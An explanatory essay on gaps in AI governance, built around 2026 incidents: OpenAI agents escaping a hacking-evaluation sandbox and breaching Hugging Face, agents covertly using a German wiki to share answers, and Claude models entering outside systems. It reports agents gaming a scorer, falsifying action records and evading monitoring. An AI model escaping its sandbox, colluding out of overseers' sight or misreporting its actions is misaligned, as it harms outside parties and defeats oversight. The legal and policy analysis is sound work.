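# AI risks that no institution owns: gaps between legal, technical, organizational and international governance

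## How AI governance is divided and when a risk has no owner

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, tests, company procedures and international agreements through which people try to control how artificial intelligence is built and used. Nobody runs all of it. Parliaments pass statutes, standards organizations publish test methods, companies set up review committees, and states sign treaties. Each of these instruments covers what its own text names, so a risk can fall outside all of them. A risk can also fall under several at once and still get no attention, because the bodies involved are allowed to act but not required to. One such case, from July 2026, began as an internal test at OpenAI and ended in a breach at another AI company, Hugging Face.

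### Four layers of control

It helps to sort all this into four layers, according to the kind of thing each one governs.

The legal layer consists of statutes and the regulators who enforce them. A leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which mainly governs products. It works much like product-safety law, in that many of its duties begin when someone supplies an AI system or model on the EU market.

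The technical layer consists of standards and tests for models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, including agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. Such a result is valuable knowledge about a model, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to act.

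The organizational layer governs the firm from within. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international standard for an "AI management system", roughly the roles, procedures and reviews a firm uses to run its AI work. A firm can be certified as meeting the standard, but the value of that certificate is open to question. *LAAF* (2026), a study of accountability mechanisms for applications that run on language models, notes that a committee can exist and meet without any record that it ever changed a deployment decision.

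The international layer governs states. Its clearest example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, so it is not yet in force. Even once it is in force, it will affect companies mostly indirectly. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures".

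### Why people speak of layers

The idea of governing AI in layers comes from internet governance. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) started from three difficulties: only a few experts understand the technology, societies disagree about what they want from it, and traditional lawmaking suits it poorly. They concluded that simple state command would not be enough, so they looked to the internet, where many bodies already shared the work of governing.

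Gasser and Almeida borrowed the idea of modularity, which engineers use to manage complex systems. Engineers group tasks that depend heavily on one another and can then mostly ignore the links between groups. Layering is one form of modularity. Gasser and Almeida cite the OSI reference model of the late 1970s, which divides network communication into layers, and David Clark's later description of cyberspace as people, information, logical building blocks and physical foundations. Their own model has three layers. The technical layer at the bottom covers data and algorithms, with principles such as auditability and fairness. The ethical layer above it covers concerns that apply to every AI application, many of them drawn from human rights. The social and legal layer on top covers creating institutions and allocating responsibility for regulation. They expected the work to proceed roughly from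 the bottom up, with standards and principles for algorithms in the near term and legislation later.

The analogy is weak at one point, because engineers specified exactly what each network layer must pass to the next, and nobody has written such a specification for governance. For example, if a tester finds that an AI system treats older insurance customers unfairly, the layered model doesn't specify which regulator must be told, or by when. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) similarly criticizes layered models in general for leaving it unclear how the layers interact in practice and how anyone should check compliance across them.

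Agarwal and Nene's version has five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. For fairness, a law requires that a system be fair, a standard defines what that involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it and a certificate records the result. For incident reporting, most jurisdictions lack a legal mandate, a shared vocabulary, a standard procedure and a certificate. Agarwal and Nene also name a "primary owner" for each layer, such as governments for laws and standards organizations for standards. However, assigning an owner to each kind of rule does not settle who owns a risk. For example, a standards organization can publish an excellent test procedure without having any duty to the people whom a certified system later harms.

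*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) divides AI technology into an infrastructure layer of chips and data centers, a logical layer of models and software, and a social layer of applications. This division makes it easier to see which part of the technology each law covers. California's frontier AI law applies mainly to the logical layer, while the AI Act's rules on high-risk applications apply mainly to the social layer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate in all three layers, and according to Sabbah and Uziel, no single national or international organization can cover everything such firms do.

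### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes up in most of the cases that follow, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines its terms. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the seller is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six roles in all, including importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives.

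Under the EU AI Act, placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. Its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer can therefore use a very capable model internally before these rules cover it.

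In the European Union, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", changed this division, with effect from 2 August 2026 according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Only the AI Office now has authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

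Suppose a developer sells an office assistant that runs on its own model. The AI Office supervises the developer, but a national authority supervises an insurer's use of the assistant. If a start-up builds a rival assistant on the same model, a national authority supervises the start-up's product, while the AI Office still supervises the model. Exceptions include AI in products under EU safety legislation and certain systems that banks or police forces provide. A national authority that suspects an infringement within the AI Office's remit can send it a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

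One reason to divide AI governance is expertise. The European Union left some systems with national authorities because specialist supervisors already watch those sectors. Jurisdiction is another reason. Schwab and colleagues observe that most states have to govern models from foreign companies they can neither license nor tax. Dividing governance also keeps power in check. The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the Commission's AI Office, oversees the AI that EU institutions use, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the AI Office's fines. Sabbah and Uziel similarly oppose handing global AI governance to the United Nations because they think it would be slow and would give undue weight to non-democratic states. A single regulator for everything is therefore not obviously better, although risks can go unaddressed at any boundary between regulators.

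### Duty, information and power

The standard definition of a risk owner in risk management is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". It comes from an International Organization for Standardization vocabulary, reproduced in the *Risk Owner* entry of the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon. For AI, knowledge should be a separate condition alongside accountability and authority. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation generally assumes the responsible party both knows the risks of its activity and can control them. AI supply chains undermine this assumption. Developers know how their models fail and users know what the models are used for, but neither group knows both, and some risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's.

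The working test from here on has three parts. A body owns a risk if it has a duty to deal with it, the information to see it and the power to change it. A risk is ownerless if no single body has all three:

Ownerless(R) ⇔ there is no body B such that Duty(B, R) ∧ Information(B, R) ∧ Power(B, R)

The word "single" matters most here. Duty, information and power may all exist, in three different offices, and the risk is still ownerless.

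*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) applies a similar test to decisions inside a company. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which someone has made an irreversible decision, but no entity had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. The paper's example is a programmer who must approve code written by AI agents. If changes arrive more slowly than she can properly check them, her approval can rest on her own review. If they arrive much faster, she still signs, but she relies on whether the automatic checks passed. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automatic checks makes this worse, because she has more results to look at and no more time to read the code. They deduce this from assumptions and measure nothing, so the paper doesn't establish how common the condition is, but it does show how a risk can lose its owner even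 when everyone follows procedure.

A risk can lack any one of the conditions while the other two hold.

Many public testing bodies lack the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that almost every evaluation body there was created without that power. Such a body can test a model but cannot make anyone fix it.

Many developers have no binding duty to evaluate their models, although they know more about them than anyone else and can retrain or withhold them. Among those twenty jurisdictions, which do not include the United States or China, only the EU imposes such a duty. Many developers test their models voluntarily, but they are free to stop.

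Regulators tend to lack information about the AI systems that companies use in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. A regulator cannot find out independently which internal systems exist or what they can do, and the oversight that might compel disclosure depends on already knowing this. A regulator with a clear duty to guard against loss of control, and strong powers to do so, could still never learn that a relevant system exists.

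The test is rough because all three conditions come in degrees. For example, a body that can fine a company next year has some power, but it cannot stop an agent today.

### Four situations that look alike

People use the word "gap" for several different problems, which are worth distinguishing because a solution to one may do nothing for another. Strictly, a gap is a risk that falls within no institution's remit, while an overlap falls within several.

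Sometimes no rule applies to a risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined which risks US federal AI documents discuss. Privacy and security, for which regulators already had categories, tend to get operational detail. Most multi-agent risks, which come from AI agents acting on one another, hardly appear. The ordinary rules on negligence and fraud remain in force even where AI documents don't mention a risk, but they depend on finding someone who did wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for a victim to pursue. A chain reaction can also spread through shared infrastructure, where no single operator can halt it.

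Where responsibilities overlap, many bodies may have relevant powers but none may be required to act first. The UK National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) describes a mild example. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology both had responsibility for AI, but the draft strategy for adopting AI in the public sector did not set out which of them was accountable for delivering it. Another rule about AI would add little here, because someone would still have to decide which department is accountable.

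A rule may also exist but not apply because a case falls below its threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both release general-purpose models but fall below that threshold, by the estimates Schwab and colleagues use. Legislators set such thresholds deliberately, and any threshold excludes some cases. Thresholds for incidents are more troubling. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California law with the AI Act, by Gomez and others, which found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to count and no duty to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their own sample. Ten minor failures with a common cause can then remain ten separate events, none of them reported to any authority.

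Finally, a rule can apply to a party that has vanished or that nobody can identify. Financial supervisors already worry about a mild form of this problem. A review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that when a known firm delegates decisions to AI, the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible. In the severe form there is no firm, and the agent that does the damage was set running by someone who cannot be traced. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) expects that AI agents at scale could produce a large amount of activity with no responsible entity behind it, and suggests that jurisdictions might treat the AI itself as the thing to sanction. A court could then name the AI in an order, but the order would have an effect only if the agent had assets to seize or somebody could find the computer it runs on and switch it off.

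## OpenAI's internal test and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI identified itself within days as the source of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. It is a large company with a security team and a safety committee, and it is headquartered in California, which already had a law on dangerous AI incidents. So if the risk still had no owner, it was not because the operator was unknown.

### From a test to another company's servers

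In early July, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking software, to see the most they could do. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. No human had told them to. OpenAI (2026) traced the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release.

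OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents' messages but decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

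Hugging Face caught the intrusion and contained it. On 16 July it published a disclosure describing roughly 17,000 automated actions. It had also told law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. The agents gained control of a research cluster the same day. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July. Its first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days earlier.

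The agents had reached other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and four accounts on four other services. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it was not doing so on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

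### What counts as a critical safety incident

Three US states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it in the same way. They are California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. Any one of four things qualifies:

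1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

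A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

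Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was small, so the first three categories do not apply. OpenAI treats the episode as a warning about loss of control, the third category, but the state laws count a loss of control only when somebody is injured or killed.

Whether the incident had to be reported therefore depends on the fourth category. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of that category and concludes that it is unclear whether the incident was covered.

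Their first difficulty was deception, because when they were writing in July, no public account said whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review published in August, found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Deception is therefore easier to show now than it was in July. However, wherever the agents' reasoning explained the tampering, the aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, and the reviewers saw no case aimed at humans. The definition requires deception to be the means of subverting a control, so a court would have to decide whether an automated scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The sandbox certainly was a control, but the agents seem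 to have got past it mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception.

Published accounts differ on whether the California law's exclusion for evaluations applies. The statute excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" is the deception of the developer that the statute describes just before. ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack particular pieces of software. OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack an unrelated company, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Arnold and Llerena read it the same way. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It also describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm,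 which leaves out the fourth category. Its conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report may still be right, but for a different reason.

That reason would be the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think it the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited monetary harm and no injuries falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. California's attorney general could argue that the element is met. Two of the statute's three routes to catastrophe happened in July: an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition also requires only that an incident demonstrate increased risk, which a small incident can do. OpenAI could fairly answer that by that standard nearly every gain in a model's abilities would count.

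The uncertainty is a defect in a reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

### What a report would have achieved

If the breach qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or until 4 August if the clock started when staff connected the incident to Hugging Face. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The office must review such a report and may pass it to other parts of government, but the statute gives it no power to halt a test. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders would not necessarily learn that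 one existed. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, as any member of the public can, but the office has no duty to review reports from the public.

California's law was the only one of the three that could be enforced at the time. New York begins enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep the same definition, so an identical breach next year would raise the same doubts in three states instead of one.

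These laws do address internal use. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must follow the framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of such risk. Violations carry penalties of up to a million dollars each. But these duties concern catastrophic risk, and a breach of one company's servers may not reach that level. Arnold and Llerena add that a duty to report assessments gives companies a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum for the assessments.

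### The AI Act and unreleased models

European law has a simpler gap. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting regime. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents, but it applies to models already on the market. A company testing an unreleased model therefore has no clear channel for reporting an incident to the AI Office, even voluntarily.

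The exemption makes sense under the usual logic of product safety, because a product in development has no customers to harm. But the agents reached Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the prototype. Küsters also notes that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities come before release, so the exemption covers the period when a developer is most likely to discover what a new model can do.

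GPT-5.6 Sol's role complicates this reading. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the prototype, but Sol agents also took part and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, it had reporting duties for that model, and the question would be whether those duties cover a copy running in-house with its safeguards reduced. The AI Office was poorly placed to pursue that question in July because, according to Küsters, wide enforcement of the Act began only in early August.

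### A break-in that nobody intended

Breaking into other people's computers has long been an offence, and that offence does not depend on thresholds for AI models. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* finds that the reported actions would probably have violated the act if a person had carried them out.

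The offences are difficult to apply because they depend on somebody's state of mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reviews the main ones. One covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information, another requires an intent to defraud, and a third requires knowingly transmitting code to cause damage. No one has shown that any OpenAI employee wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents sometimes recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorized, but no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

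Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor might be able to use section 1030(a)(5)(B), under which recklessness about damage is enough. OpenAI had very capable models work on hacking, with safeguards off and one indirect link to the outside world, and a prosecutor could call that reckless. The theory's weak point is that the provision still requires intentional access without authorization, and recklessness matters only for the damage that follows. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that launching the test amounted to intentionally accessing Hugging Face.

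The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released a program he had written to spread to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents away from them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose software update had damaged a car's system, but the carmaker, like Morris, had released its software intentionally. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. The order makes a prosecution more likely but does not make intent easier to prove.

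Civil law offers another route. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most lawsuits to rest on negligence, which requires a failure to take precautions against foreseeable harm but not intent. Each publicized incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. But a negligence claim usually needs a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies then investigated the breach together.

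### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI ran the main investigation itself. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check its account, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from the case.

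METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out the independent assessment. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from its unreleased model and enough computing access to analyze them quickly. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

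OpenAI still set the terms of the review. Greenblatt's (2026) summary states that OpenAI chose the period it covered, 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked a removal.

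The review's scope mattered more than the redactions. The reviewers examined how the agents behaved, so most of what the public knows about why staff missed the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the same method would fail catastrophically in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had originally planned for two days, then invited the reviewers back twice after the first data proved inadequate. The reviewers praised the exercise as a precedent. METR has since proposed a stricter standard, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability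 to run the models involved.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found matters that the company still had not disclosed. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, and for the most severe alerts it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the decision of 27 June fairly directly, though OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it.

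### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

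These intrusions fit the fourth category of the state definitions even less well than the Hugging Face breach does. By Anthropic's account, the models already had internet access, so they did not have to deceive anyone to get it. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion there and announced it, so OpenAI faced an incident that was already public. By contrast, two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity. They might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not read its own logs and disclosed what it found.

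### California goes to court

The largest legal response so far relies on a law much broader than SB 53's definition of an incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). On 16 November 2026 he sued the company under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI failed to stop its agents from hacking Hugging Face and deceived the public about that attack and similar incidents. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants the court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes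 after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that no incident report had made public. How serious this is depends on what OpenAI counted, since a loss of control could be anything from a blocked attempt to another breach like the one at Hugging Face. The state says it could not find out because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations, but it got even this much information only by investigating after a widely known breach.

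### Who had duty, information and power

The risk here is that a company's internal test harms an outsider. The table applies the three conditions to the bodies that came closest to owning that risk in July 2026.

| Body | Duty | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clear for catastrophic risk, disputed for lesser harm to outsiders | Held in pieces by different teams until 20 July | Could stop the test at any time |
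| Hugging Face | To protect its own platform | Saw the attack but not its source | Over its own servers only |
| California Office of Emergency Services | To review developers' incident reports | Only what others report | None over a test |
| California attorney general | No duty to prevent the harm in advance | By subpoena, after the breach | Lawsuits and penalties |
| EU AI Office | Probably none for an unreleased model | No clear reporting channel | Wide enforcement only from August |
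| METR and Redwood Research | None | Six days of access, after the breach | None |

No row has all three, so on the strict test no one owned the risk when the agents left the sandbox. Only OpenAI came close. It had the power throughout, and its staff had most of the information, although the people who saw the warnings in May were not the ones who restarted the tests in July.

The California case may help settle the remaining question, which is whether OpenAI had a duty to protect outsiders from its own tests. If the court finds that it did, OpenAI had both the duty and the power to act, and it failed because its teams did not put together what they knew. Better escalation inside OpenAI would then do more good than another regulator. If the court finds no such duty, OpenAI was free to treat the safety of Hugging Face's servers as good practice rather than an obligation, and so is every other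 developer running the same kind of test, for harms below the catastrophic threshold.

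## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

Starting in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another group of OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board to help one another cheat. The breach had an obvious victim, but it is hard to say whether the wiki takeover harmed anyone.

### Two months of posts

According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report by the researchers who found the posts, OpenAI had set the agents timed research exercises, usually five questions to look up online. In one example, an agent had about 15 minutes for the first question and about a minute for each later one. The researchers could not tell whether the exercises were for training or testing. They believe OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not to write on it.

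The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May. They first succeeded on 24 May, on DseWiki, which had previously received about 20 edits in a decade. Initially they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began writing to one another directly, and about 13,000 edits followed within a week, according to TechSpot. Some agents got questions that others had already answered, so they could copy the answer almost instantly.

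A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents posted backups. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped the next day, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

Published counts differ because they measure different things. The researchers counted about 18,000 agent posts across all the sites they examined. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts roughly 17,000 of those on DseWiki, with the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The first news story's figure of "more than 15,000" edits also covers DseWiki alone. TechSpot's figure of 14,666 counts the edits in the researchers' published dataset, which covers 4,584 pages and 3,103 agent names. The researchers could not recover every deleted page, and they later added more sites to their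 report, so the totals also depend on when the count was made.

### Who found out, and when

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorized agent activity. They shared their report with Reuters, where Seetharaman and Satter broke the story on 4 September in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The evidence pointing to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

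Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept quiet about it while they dealt with Hugging Face. Some staff appear to have known much earlier, since the wiki's logs show visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI on 26 June alone. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one.

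OpenAI says it treated the episode as research. The company had historically written up misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, in papers and in the documents that accompany a new model. The Hugging Face breach compromised another company's security, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and made it public. This is a reasonable way to divide work among departments, but it meant that the public would hear about the wiki only if OpenAI chose to write about it.

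Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that two U.S. representatives had written to OpenAI after the July breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI had refused to answer their questions. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the company's reply to 31 August and calls the omission a cover-up.

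### Why no deadline clearly applied

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan. It is unclear whether state laws covered the Hugging Face breach, and they are even less likely to cover this incident, because it would be difficult to argue that posts on a disused wiki demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

European law comes closer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it does not specify a number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

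| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | Did the wiki incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Doubtful |
| A death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | No such harm shown |

Press accounts seem to disagree about these deadlines because each gives only some of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists five and 15 days. Nolan lists two and 15 days and attributes them to Article 55 itself.

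The five-day deadline comes closest to applying. The agents had tried to tamper with the wiki's website, which Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description. Even if Olejnik is right, an attempt against a hobby site is not obviously a serious breach. The agents stole nothing, and the only known harm was the loss of a volunteer's time. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI identified a real gap in the European rules but overstated its case by saying that no clear standard existed.

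The exemption for unreleased models adds further doubt, because when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident, neither had said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on a model already on the EU market.

### The report to Brussels

OpenAI filed a report anyway. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received one, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the filing date matters most under a duty to report without undue delay. If OpenAI filed only after the Reuters story, about eleven weeks had passed since addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki.

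It is also unclear whether OpenAI thought it was obliged to report the incident or filed as a precaution. A precautionary filing would be understandable, because the Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. Regnier said that the Commission remained in close contact with the company. The Commission had announced no enforcement step at that point.

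### OpenAI's own reporting rules

When OpenAI confirmed the incident, it promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing misalignment. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other incidents.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice in the meantime, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks an incident should be public and is overruled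 can take the matter to senior leadership.

These thresholds depend on how much investigation a case needs, not on how much harm it did. That is an improvement on the European deadlines for incidents like the one on the wiki, where there was little harm to measure. OpenAI also says it leans toward disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain. But its own staff decide what counts as misalignment worth reporting, and the company says it still wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and others. Also, because the wiki incident involved several outside websites, a repeat might well end up on the slowest track, which doesn't have the six-day or 12-day limit.

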